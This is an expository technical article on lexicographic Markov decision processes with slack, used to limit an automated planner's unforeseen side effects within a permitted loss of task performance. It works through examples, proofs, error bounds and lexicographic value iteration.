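# Lexicographic planning with slack: doing the task first and limiting side effects within an allowed loss

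## Side effects, Markov decision processes and the idea of slack

In lexicographic planning with slack, an automated planner puts its assigned task first and then causes as little unintended harm as it can within a stated loss of task performance. The standard example is a robot that must push a box to a destination as quickly as possible. Its designers gave it a model of where it can go, how the box moves and how long each step takes, which is everything that affects speed, but they overlooked what pushing a box does to a rug. The quickest path crosses a rug, so the robot takes that path and dirties the rug. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give this as an example of a *negative side effect*, which is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that the agent's model of its task leaves out. In this literature,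 an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a robot or a program.

The robot has not malfunctioned, because the path over the rug is the best one according to its model. A better optimizer using the same model would find the same path. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2021), collect similar cases from products in use. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped for seagulls standing on the street. Their goal was sound and matched what the users wanted, and they lacked only the information that edging forward startles a bird into moving. Designers cannot list all such information in advance, because they do not know every house and street where the product will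 run, and users differ in what they mind.

Rewriting an agent's objective after someone notices a side effect may degrade the task or introduce new risks, so the designer has to test the whole system again and perhaps withdraw it in the meantime. The 2022 article by Saisubramanian and colleagues instead keeps the tested model of the task unchanged and adds a second objective, avoiding side effects. Because the two objectives can conflict, planning then requires a rule for handling both.

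### Planning as a Markov decision process

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models sequential choice with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each other state, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next, and what it costs, depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the box-pushing problem on which Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their method, a state records the robot's two coordinates, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface in the current cell. Every action costs one unit of time. The robot's original model therefore includes the surface type but attaches no cost to soiling the surface.

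A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, to take in each state. Unlike a fixed list of moves, it also covers states that the agent reaches by accident. Planners compare policies by *expected cost*, the average total cost over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose that a push moves the box one cell with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place, and that the robot keeps trying. If each push takes one time step and E is the expected time per cell, then E = 1 + 0.2E, because the robot always pushes once and has a 0.2 probability of failing and having to start again. Hence E = 1.25, and a path of eight cells has an expected cost of 10, although a particular run may take eight pushes or thirteen.

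Some problems have no natural end, so the total cost could grow without limit. Planners usually prevent this with a *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and multiply each cost by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the 2022 experiments, a cost of 1 incurred twenty steps ahead counts as about 0.36, and a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20. Tasks that end at a goal don't need discounting if the agent is certain to reach it.

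Write C₁(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s as far as the assigned task is concerned, and s₀ for the start state. The *task cost* of a policy π is the expected total

V₁(π) = E[ C₁(s₀, a₀) + γC₁(s₁, a₁) + γ²C₁(s₂, a₂) + … ],

with γ = 1 where there is no discounting. A second function, C₂(s, a), gives the penalty for the side effects of each step, and its expected total V₂(π) is the policy's *side-effect penalty*. In the box-pushing tests C₂ was 10 for pushing the box over a surface that suffers severely, 5 for one that suffers mildly, and 0 elsewhere. These numbers express what a particular user minds, and the agent starts without them; it has to learn C₂ from feedback after deployment. Much of the literature works with rewards to maximize instead of costs to minimize. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so a permitted loss of reward is the same thing as a permitted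 rise in cost.

### Strict priority

One simple rule for two objectives of unequal rank is the *lexicographic order*, which considers the second objective only among options that tie on the first, just as a dictionary sorts by second letter only among words that share the first. Under this rule, the robot's planner finds the policies with the lowest task cost and, among those, chooses the one with the lowest side-effect penalty. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that an infinitesimal gain in the first objective outranks a large gain in the second. The planner would therefore choose a path that takes 10 minutes and ruins the rug over one that takes a second longer and leaves the rug clean.

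Such a rule helps when the task has many equally good solutions. On an open grid, a robot that must go three cells east and four cells north can take any of 35 seven-step paths. If the rug lies under only some of them, the strict order makes the robot steer the box around it without taking extra steps. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, recommended formulating problems this way when several solutions are optimal and a further criterion can choose among them. But if the rug stretches across all 35 paths, or if one path is faster than the rest by even a fraction of a second, the second objective no longer affects which path the robot takes.

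In many problems, as Saisubramanian and colleagues observe, no policy that is optimal for the task avoids all side effects. The strict order then permits only policies that do some harm, even if a harmless policy would perform the task almost as well. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, called the strict order "too rigid" for a related reason. In their example, safety ranks above expense, so a planner must turn down a large saving whenever it carries even a minimal risk.

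### Slack

The remedy is to widen the first set. Let V₁* be the lowest task cost that any policy achieves. The *slack*, written δ, is the largest permitted rise in expected task cost above that optimum, and the planner now looks for the policy that

minimizes V₂(π) among all policies with V₁(π) ≤ V₁* + δ.

Setting δ = 0 restores the strict order. With a positive δ, the planner may also consider policies that are slightly worse at the task, and some of these may do less harm. In the conference talk *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian (2021) gave an example in which the best achievable task cost is 10 and the slack is 5, so any policy with a task cost from 10 to 15 is acceptable. Slack has the same unit as the task cost, so a user can state it as "up to five minutes longer" without saying how many minutes a clean rug is worth.

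A small invented example makes the effect visible. Four routes part at the start state, and each leads to the goal without further choices.

| Route | Task cost | Side-effect penalty | Rise above the lowest task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 16 | 0 | 6 |

Route A goes straight over the rug, B and C touch parts of it, and D goes all the way round. Only A is fastest and only D is harmless, so no policy is both. The best single route for each of four slack values is as follows.

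| Slack δ | Limit on task cost | Routes within the limit | Best single route | Its penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | A | A | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | A, B | B | 5 |
| 4 | 14 | A, B, C | C | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | A, B, C, D | D | 0 |

The chosen route changes only at certain values of slack. A slack of 1 still gives A, since no other route takes 11 units of time or less, and a slack of 3 gives the same route as a slack of 2. Slack beyond 6 has no further benefit, because D already brings the penalty to zero. The first 2 units of slack remove 15 points of penalty, the next 2 remove 1, and the last 2 remove the remaining 4. At δ = 4 the planner still chooses C over B, taking 2 more units of time to reduce the penalty by 1 point, because within the limit the rule considers time only to break ties.

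The table refers to the best *single* route because an agent that can pick its route at random, with suitable probabilities, can sometimes do better on average within the same limit. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) shows this for problems of this type.

The 2022 article argues that people's willingness to accept a slower machine in exchange for less mess depends on how much slower it is. If a robot needed ten times as long to go round the rug, its owner might prefer some dirt. The 2021 talk reports a survey, run on the crowdwork platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 183 valid responses for each of two products: a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that takes potholes fast and brakes harshly at stop signs. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted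 as few as possible. They were also generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, and more so for the car than for the vacuum cleaner. Answers about imagined products are weak evidence of how owners would behave, but these answers fit a rule that neither forbids side effects outright nor ignores them.

### Origins

Researchers ranked objectives in sequential planning long before they used such rankings to limit side effects. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* (1974) replaced the numerical objective of dynamic programming, the standard stage-by-stage planning method, with preference relations, and gave conditions under which the method still finds an optimal sequence of decisions. In 1975 Sobel extended this *ordinal dynamic programming* from a finite to an infinite number of stages. In 1998 Gábor and colleagues brought the approach to reinforcement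 learning, where an agent learns from experience instead of planning with a known model. They compared policies by vectors of values under a fixed ordering. Mouaddib's *Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning* (2004) treated path planning as an MDP with a multi-dimensional value function, and Wray and colleagues describe his work as using a strict lexicographic order. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib added slack in 2015 and named their model the lexicographic MDP. They also let the ranking depend on the state. In their main example, a tired driver of a semi-autonomous car puts roads on which the car can drive itself first, with no slack, while a rested driver puts travel time first and allows some slack for easier roads. In 2020 *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, applied the model to harm that the designer had not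 foreseen, ranking the assigned task first and side effects second.

### Which side effects the method is for

A rule that ranks the task above avoiding harm would be unsuitable for a machine that can injure people. In the four-route example, a slack of 0 selects A whether its penalty is 20 or 20 million. The 2022 article therefore considers only side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and that do not prevent the agent from completing its task. The 2021 survey article places the 2020 method in the same class and states that it does not suit safety-critical consequences because the task has priority. A self-driving car that fails to recognize a construction worker's hand signals needs a redesign, and its operator should take it off the road until then. A car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles annoys them, but probably not enough for anyone to withdraw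 it. The survey conjectures that many side effects fall in this middle range, too serious to ignore but not serious enough to justify suspending the service. The 2022 article also assumes that side effects are deterministic, meaning that a given action in a given state always produces the same ones.

A side effect in this class is *avoidable* if some policy completes the task with no chance of causing it, and *unavoidable* otherwise. The splash is unavoidable for a car that can drive at only one speed if every road to the destination has puddles, and the soiled rug is unavoidable if the rug covers the whole floor. The definition does not depend on task cost. In the four-route example, route D makes the harm avoidable and would do so even at a task cost of 160, although perhaps nobody would grant the slack of 150 that it would then require. Without D, the harm would be unavoidable whatever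 the slack, but a slack of 4 would still reduce the penalty from 20 to 4. Several earlier methods assumed that the agent could avoid all side effects. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a short first account of their approach, present the ability to handle both kinds as one of its advantages.

An *immediate* or *Markovian* side effect appears directly after an action in a state, as dirt appears when the box slides onto the rug. Each step then has its own penalty, and a route's penalty is the sum over its steps, as the function C₂ requires. Other side effects depend on the trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues consider a passenger who tolerates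 occasional fast drives through puddles but not frequent ones. In one version of their example, the side effect arises only if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its journey, so on a journey of 100 steps, 30 such steps cause it but 20 do not. A fixed penalty per puddle can't reproduce this pattern, because it would also penalise the journey with 20.

A designer can sometimes restore the Markov property by adding memory to the state, here a count of the puddles and of the steps so far. This makes the problem much larger, because the planner must treat the same street corner as a different state for every combination of counts, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that the task itself may become intractable to plan. Leaving a feature out of the state can break the Markov property. If the robot's state recorded only whether it was pushing the box, and neither its position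 nor the surface, the same push in the same state would soil a rug on one occasion and do no harm on another, and the robot could not tell the two apart.

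## The lexicographic model and what its task guarantee means

When every side effect follows directly from one action in one state, its penalty has the same form as a task cost, and a single model can hold both. Wray and colleagues defined such a model, the *lexicographic Markov decision process* (LMDP), as a tuple of seven parts, (S, A, T, R, δ, P, o):

- S, A and T are the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, with finitely many states and actions.
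- R is a list of k reward functions, one for each objective. Reversing their signs turns them into cost functions C₁, …, C_k.
- δ is the list of slacks. The lowest objective has nothing below it to benefit from slack, so later papers list only k − 1 of them.
- P divides the states into groups.
- o contains a ranking of the objectives for each group.

The groups and their rankings let priorities change with the situation, as in the car that puts easy roads first once its driver is tired. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) let the reward functions change as well. Their car puts travel time first on a highway, pedestrian safety first in a busy urban area, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. A policy assembled from several rankings can make the agent go round in circles, because each part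 is computed without considering the others. Rustagi and colleagues check whether the agent can still reach the goal from every state, and where it cannot, they recompute the policy, starting with the least important context. Work on side effects uses one ranking everywhere, which avoids this problem, so P and o are not used further here.

With a single ranking, the planner takes the objectives in turn. Let V_i(π) be the expected total of C_i from s₀ under policy π. In the form that Miura and colleagues use,

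V₁* = the minimum of V₁(π) over all policies,

V₂* = the minimum of V₂(π) over policies with V₁(π) ≤ V₁* + δ₁,

V₃* = the minimum of V₃(π) over policies with V₁(π) ≤ V₁* + δ₁ and V₂(π) ≤ V₂* + δ₂,

and so on down to V_k*. A policy that attains V_k* within all the limits solves the problem.

Each objective's optimum depends on the slacks of the objectives ranked above it, so with three objectives, more slack on the first can worsen the result on the third. Suppose the four routes also differ in battery use, ranked third, with 3 units for B, 5 for C and 8 for D, and the planner can choose only single routes. With δ₁ = 4 and δ₂ = 1, D is too slow and C has the lowest penalty, 4, so the limit on the penalty is 5. Both B and C meet it, and the planner chooses B because it uses less battery. If the user raises δ₁ to 6, D becomes available, the lowest penalty falls to 0 and the limit falls to 1.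 Only D now meets the limit, and battery use rises from 3 to 8. Miura and colleagues mention this effect for a racing-car problem with three costs, where the results fluctuated as they increased the slacks. It can't occur with two objectives, because more slack only adds policies to choose from.

An objective doesn't have to be a sum of step costs. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), the first objective is the highest cost of any single step, so the agent's state must include the highest cost so far. Lower-priority objectives can still be sums. Side-effect planning uses sums for both of its objectives.

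### The augmented MDP

Saisubramanian and colleagues build their LMDP from the agent's existing model. Their *augmented MDP* keeps that model's states, actions, transition probabilities and task reward, and adds a second reward function for the side-effect penalty, a ranking with the task first, and one slack δ. With only two objectives, the sequence of optima above ends at V₂*. This gives the rule from the four-route example, which is to minimize the side-effect penalty while keeping the task cost within V₁* + δ.

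They give two reasons for keeping the two reward functions apart. Users can more easily understand and control the trade-off, and learning about side effects cannot corrupt the part of the model that concerns the task. A wrong penalty function therefore can't break the limit on task cost, because only T and C₁ determine which policies meet it. A robot that has wrongly learned to avoid a bare floor will make pointless detours, but according to its model these add at most δ to the task cost.

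Keeping the original states also restricts what the agent can learn, since the penalty can depend only on features already in the states. If the states include a rug but not its value, the same penalty applies to a cheap rug and an antique. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose using the expected penalty. If the right penalty is 5 for nine rugs in ten and 100 for the other, the planner uses 14.5 for every rug, which is too much for the cheap rugs and far too little for the antique.

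### When a solution exists

If the task has an optimal policy, that policy always meets the limit V₁* + δ, because its task cost is V₁*. A limit fixed in advance may be impossible to meet. In the example, no route meets a limit of 9 units of time. But an agent can stay within a limit without ever finishing the task, so a useful existence result must also show that the chosen policy reaches the goal.

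Miura and colleagues prove this for *stochastic shortest path problems*, which are MDPs without discounting in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and pays nothing after arriving. A policy is *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. At least one proper policy exists.
2. Every improper policy has an infinite task cost from the start state.

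Under these assumptions, the lexicographic problem has an optimal policy that is proper, whatever the number of objectives and the size of the slacks.

The proof adds one objective at a time. With the task alone, the problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, for which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved the result in 1991. Assume the theorem holds for k objectives, and let π be an optimal proper policy for them. The next objective adds one limit, V_k ≤ V_k* + δ_k. π meets this limit because V_k(π) = V_k*, so at least one policy satisfies every limit. Miura and colleagues write the search for the best such policy as a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. A linear program attains its minimum if it has a feasible solution and its objective can't decrease without bound, and both conditions hold here. The resulting policy satisfies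 the limit on task cost, so its task cost is finite, and by the second assumption it is proper.

The second assumption concerns only the task cost. It is needed because, if the robot could wait at no cost, waiting forever would have a task cost of 0, compared with 10 for route A. V₁* would then be 0, and a slack of 6 would exclude every route to the goal. If each step of waiting costs one unit of time, waiting forever has an infinite task cost and no longer causes those routes to be excluded.

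The side-effect penalty needs no such charge. On a bare floor the robot does no harm, so it can circle there forever with a penalty of 0. If the penalty were the only objective and route D did not exist, circling would beat every route to the goal. The limit on task cost prevents endless circling because every lap takes time. Miura and colleagues consider it useful in practice to allow zero-cost loops in the lower objectives, because a cost for something like hitting an object is zero in most states.

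Discounting weakens the protection. With γ = 0.95 and a cost of 1 per step, an agent that never finishes has a total cost of 20 instead of infinity, while a path of 60 steps to the goal costs about 19.1. The best policy within the limit still exists, but a slack of 1 admits policies that never finish the task. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a very high slack can let the agent leave its task undone to avoid side effects. In a long discounted task, even a slack that looks small can allow this.

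### Why randomized policies can do better

An ordinary MDP with one objective has an optimal policy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it fixes one action for each state. With slack, a deterministic optimal policy is no longer guaranteed. Miura and colleagues show this with an example in which two paths lead from the start to the goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 and 0. The lowest first cost is 0, so with δ = 0.3 the only deterministic policy within the limit takes the upper path, which has a second cost of 1. A policy that takes the lower path with probability 0.3 has an expected first cost of 0.3, which is within the limit, and reduces the expected second cost to 0.7.

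The same thing happens with the four routes. At δ = 4 the best single route is C, with a task cost of 14 and a penalty of 4. If the robot instead picks B or D with equal probability, its expected task cost is (12 + 16)/2 = 14 and its expected penalty is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5.

| Slack δ | Best single route | Its penalty | Best random choice | Its expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 20 | A always | 20 |
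| 1 | A | 20 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 12.5 |
| 2 | B | 5 | B always | 5 |
| 3 | B | 5 | B 3/4, D 1/4 | 3.75 |
| 4 | C | 4 | B 1/2, D 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | C | 4 | B 1/4, D 3/4 | 1.25 |
| 6 | D | 0 | D always | 0 |

At δ = 1, 3 and 5, single routes leave part of the slack unused, but a random choice between routes can use all of it. On a graph of penalty against task cost, the mixtures of two routes form the straight line between them. The lowest lines run from A to B and from B to D. C lies above them, so the best random choice never includes C. With one limit, the planner never has to mix more than two deterministic policies.

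In a larger problem, the agent can choose its action at random in each state instead of randomly choosing a whole route at the start. A policy that randomizes this way, using only the present state, can do as well as any policy that remembers its history. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, cite this as an established result for constraints on the expected value of a sum.

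The lower average matters more the more often the robot does the job. Over a hundred deliveries, choosing between B and D with equal probability will probably do less damage than C. In a single delivery, it results in either a penalty of 5, which is worse than C's, or no penalty. A random policy is also harder to explain to the person whose rug the robot crossed. Miura and colleagues accept that deterministic policies can still be useful where people must be able to interpret them, although finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

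### An average over runs

The limit applies to the expected task cost, so individual runs can exceed it. For example, a policy that finishes in 10 minutes nine times out of ten and in 70 minutes otherwise has an expected cost of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70 = 16 minutes. If the lowest possible expected cost is 10 minutes, this policy satisfies a slack of 6, even though one run in ten takes an hour longer than the rest.

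Castellano and colleagues compare a limit on the average with a limit on every run. In their example, an agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5 in any run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has a damage of 5. If only the *expected* damage must stay within 5, the best policy that depends only on the current state goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About 17% of its runs then end without damage, and about 13% have more than 10 units. Both policies earn 5 on average, so a planner that limits only the average rates them equally. The same applies to task time under slack, because slack also limits only the average of a total.

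To stay within a limit on every run, an agent needs to know how much of its budget remains, because going left is correct the fifth time but wrong the sixth. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, so a budget of 5 turns each original state into six.

Some tasks have no policy that could meet such a limit. If each push succeeds with probability 0.8, an eight-cell path has no maximum number of pushes, although very large numbers are unlikely. A *chance constraint* instead limits how often runs go over budget. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026), each constraint consists of a cost, a budget and an allowed probability of exceeding the budget. The eight-cell path takes more than 16 pushes in only about 0.15% of runs, so it would easily satisfy a budget of 16 with an allowed probability of 1%. The policy that takes either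 10 or 70 minutes would violate this constraint, although its expected cost is exactly 16.

### One start state and one task

The limit also applies only to the expected total cost from the start state. Suppose a door on the robot's route is closed one day in ten, and the robot must then either cross the rug or take a 60-minute detour. Planning to take the detour raises the expected cost from the start state by 0.1 × 60 = 6, which a slack of 6 allows. But when the door is closed, the robot loses 60 minutes. The algorithm of Wray and colleagues avoids this by bounding the loss from every state.

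Whether the detour keeps the robot within its allowed loss depends on how much time it loses on days when the door is open, so the planner can't choose the action at the door by considering that state alone. Standard planning methods use the Bellman equations to find the best action in a state from the values of the states that may follow. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that these equations may not hold when a constraint limits the expected total from the initial state.

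Replanning can use the same slack twice. If the robot has lost 6 minutes by the middle of its journey and then replans with a slack of 6 minutes, the planner measures the new loss from the robot's present position, so the whole journey can take 12 minutes longer than necessary. To keep the original limit, the designer has to give the second plan only the slack that remains.

Losses also add up over repeated tasks. A robot that takes 10 minutes per delivery makes 48 deliveries in an eight-hour day, while one that takes 16 minutes makes 30. Someone who agrees to "up to six minutes longer" may not have intended to give up 18 deliveries a day. The designer can instead treat the whole day as one task with one slack, but each state must then record which deliveries remain, which makes the model much larger.

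### Errors in the agent's model

The planner calculates both the optimum and the cost of its chosen policy from the agent's model. If the model is wrong, the actual rise in task cost can exceed δ. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far wrong these calculations can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1, and it applies equally to costs in that range. Let ε_C be the largest error in the cost of a step. Let ε_T be the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured for each state by adding up the absolute errors over all next states. For every policy π, the actual cost V(π) and the modelled cost V̂(π) then satisfy

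|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε_C/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Take a model with correct transition probabilities, step costs wrong by at most 0.1, and γ = 0.95. The modelled cost of any policy is then wrong by at most 0.1 × 20 = 2. With a slack of 6, the actual rise in task cost splits into three parts:

V₁(π) − V₁* = [V₁(π) − V̂₁(π)] + [V̂₁(π) − V̂₁*] + [V̂₁* − V₁*] ≤ 2 + 6 + 2 = 10.

The first 2 is the error in the cost of the chosen policy, and the 6 is the slack. The last 2 is there because the modelled optimum V̂₁* can't exceed the modelled cost of the truly fastest policy, and that modelled cost is at most 2 above the actual cost. Lobel and Parr use the same steps for an agent without slack and find that it can lose twice the error in value, which is 4 here.

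The rise reaches its worst case of 10 only if the model underestimates the cost of the chosen policy by 0.1 at every step and overestimates the cost of the fastest policy by the same amount. If a task has no end and the model underestimates the cost of every action by exactly 0.1, the errors cancel and the rise stays within 6.

Errors in the transition probabilities can have a larger effect. Suppose the model gives a push a success probability of 0.80 and the true figure is 0.79. The probabilities of success and failure are then each off by 0.01, so ε_T = 0.02. At γ = 0.95 the transition term is 190 × 0.02 = 3.8, so even with perfect costs the bound on the rise grows from 6 to 6 + 2 × 3.8 = 13.6. When steps can cost more than 1, the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) multiplies this term by the largest possible step cost. In the driving problem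 of Saisubramanian and colleagues, a move at low speed costs 2, so an error of the same size would contribute 7.6 per policy instead of 3.8.

Long tasks make this worse. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the transition term grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens the horizon from 20 steps to 100, which makes the cost term 5 times as large and the transition term about 26 times as large.

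For large errors the lemma is too pessimistic. A true success probability of 0.70 would make ε_T = 0.2 and the transition term 38, although no total can exceed 20 when each step costs at most 1. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof misplaces the same amount of probability again at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead follow the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At each step this share keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of its previous size, which leads to the bound

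1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_C)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the push with a true success probability of 0.70, the new bound is 13.1 instead of 38. Some pairs of two-state models differ by exactly this bound, so no smaller bound holds in general. With correct transition probabilities, the new bound equals the old one, and the error of 2 in the worked case is unchanged.

Slack may expose the agent to such errors. Saisubramanian and colleagues rely on the existing model being reliable for the assigned task. But if developers tested the robot mainly on its fastest route, they know more about A than about D, and slack may send the robot along D. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* accounts for this with a term that depends on how far the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. Testing the robot on likely detours would therefore make the limit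 on task cost more trustworthy.

### No ceiling on harm

The limit protects only the task. The planner compares penalties only with one another, so with a slack of 0 it selects route A however large the route's penalty, and with a positive slack it allows the robot the same extra time however serious the harm.

The penalty is also an average. Suppose a fifth route takes 14 units of time and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident with a penalty of 2,000. Its expected penalty is 2, so at δ = 4 the planner prefers it to choosing B or D with equal probability, which has an expected penalty of 2.5. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that side effects are deterministic, but this doesn't rule out such a gamble, because an action that does no harm itself may move the robot at random to a state where every available action does serious harm. A designer who needs a firm limit on harm has to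 add it as a separate constraint, and for some tasks no policy will satisfy it.

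## Dividing the slack among states: lexicographic value iteration

The limit V₁(π) ≤ V₁* + δ applies to a whole policy, but the standard methods for solving an MDP choose actions one state at a time. *Lexicographic value iteration* (LVI), which Wray and colleagues published with the LMDP, adapts the limit to those methods. It replaces the slack δ on the whole task with a *local slack* η, the largest loss permitted from one action choice, and applies η in every state separately.

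### The algorithm

LVI builds on *value iteration*, which starts with a guess at the lowest cost from each state and improves it by repeatedly adding the cost of one step to the guessed cost of whatever follows. For a push that succeeds with probability 0.8, a first guess of 0 becomes 1, then 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, then 1.24 and 1.248, approaching the true value of 1.25. With one task and one side-effect penalty, LVI takes four steps:

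1. **Solve the task.** Value iteration on C₁ alone gives V₁(s), the lowest task cost from each state s. It also gives, for each action, Q₁(s, a) = C₁(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V₁(s′), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the task cost of taking action a once and then doing whatever is best for the task.
2. **Compute the losses.** The loss of an action is L(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − V₁(s). The best action in each state has a loss of 0.
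3. **Remove actions.** In each state, LVI keeps only the actions whose loss is at most η. The best action always survives, so no state is left without one.
4. **Minimize the penalty.** A second round of value iteration, this time on C₂, chooses among the remaining actions.

If there is a third objective, LVI removes more actions based on their losses on the second objective and continues in the same way. With η = 0, it follows the strict lexicographic order. Step 4 does not use the task cost, so only the removal of actions in step 3 protects the task.

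### From a loss per step to a total loss

Suppose that a policy π uses only actions that survived step 3, and let D(s) be the rise in its task cost above the optimum when it starts from state s. The first action contributes its own loss, and the rest of the rise comes from the states that follow:

D(s) = L(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) D(s′).

Substituting this equation into itself again and again turns D(s) into the expected value of L₀ + γL₁ + γ²L₂ + …, where L_t is the loss of the action taken at step t. No loss exceeds η, so

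D(s) ≤ η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

Wray and colleagues prove this bound and therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, which keeps the total rise within δ. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 6, the local slack η is 0.3. They describe the result as a worst-case guarantee because it assumes that the policy loses the full local slack in every state, and they add that a designer can relax it in practice.

The bound holds from every state, which is more than the model requires. For example, at the door that is closed one day in ten, LVI removes the 60-minute detour unless η is at least 60. The rule also depends only on the current state, so a robot that replans halfway with the same η gets the same policy (apart from ties) and can't use its slack twice.

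With three objectives, LVI's bound on the second does not guarantee the model's limit of V₂* + δ₂. LVI measures the second objective's losses from the best value that the surviving actions allow. If step 3 has removed too many actions, this value is worse than V₂*, and a policy within δ₂ of it may exceed that limit.

### Too strict or too loose

The local slack that guarantees a total loss of at most δ can also exclude routes that meet this limit. In the four-route example, let the task costs of 10, 12, 14 and 16 be discounted totals, with γ = 0.95 and δ = 6. The robot has a choice only at the start state, where the losses for A, B, C and D are 0, 2, 4 and 6. With the safe local slack of 0.3, LVI removes B, C and D and sends the robot along A, which has a penalty of 20. D has a penalty of 0, and its task cost of 16 is exactly at the limit.

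LVI rejects D because it reserves part of the slack for losses at later steps, and on these routes there are none. A state that doesn't use its allowance can't pass it on to another. The designer can admit D by raising η, but then the general bound no longer guarantees a rise of at most 6:

| Local slack η | Routes kept | LVI's choice | Its penalty | Actual rise in task cost | General bound η/(1 − γ) |
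|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A | A | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | A, B | B | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | A, B, C | C | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 6 | A, B, C, D | D | 0 | 6 | 120 |

Some problems reach a bound of 120. Suppose a patrol robot never finishes and at every step can take either a dirty path at a cost of 1 or a clean path at a cost of 7. Always taking the dirty path costs 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in total. Taking the clean path once and the dirty path from then on costs 7 + 0.95 × 20 = 26, a loss of 6, so η = 6 permits it. But the robot faces the same choice at every step, and LVI picks the clean path each time. The total is then 7 × 20 = 140, which is 120 above the optimum.

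A designer who knows the problem can do better than the general formula. If no run passes through more than N states in which a surviving action has a positive loss, then η = δ/N is safe, because at most N terms of the sum are positive. The four routes have one such state, so η = 6 is safe there.

This does not help when there are many similar choices. Suppose the robot passes ten doorways and at each one can make a detour that takes 2 extra units of time and saves 15 points of penalty, without discounting. A slack of 6 would allow three detours and reduce the penalty from 150 to 105. Dividing the slack by ten gives η = 0.6, which permits none of them. Once η reaches 2, all ten are permitted and LVI takes them all, adding 20 units of time. No value of η produces three detours, because the rule treats identical choices the same way.

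### Why the safe local slack vanishes

As γ approaches 1, η = (1 − γ)δ approaches 0, because weaker discounting spreads the same slack over more steps. For δ = 6, η is 0.3 at γ = 0.95, 0.06 at γ = 0.99 and 0.006 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, any fixed positive loss could recur until the total exceeded every limit, so the formula allows only η = 0 and LVI returns to the strict order. This affects many tasks that end at a goal, since they have no discounting.

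With discounting, whether the formula permits a detour depends on how far the robot is from the goal, for a reason that has little to do with the task. On an open grid where every move costs 1, a step away from the goal adds two moves. If the shortest path still has n moves, the step loses γⁿ(1 + γ), because the extra moves come at the end, where they are discounted most. At γ = 0.95, a slack of 6 allows a loss of 0.3 at each state. LVI therefore forbids a step away from the goal when the robot is fewer than 37 moves from it and permits one when the robot is farther away.

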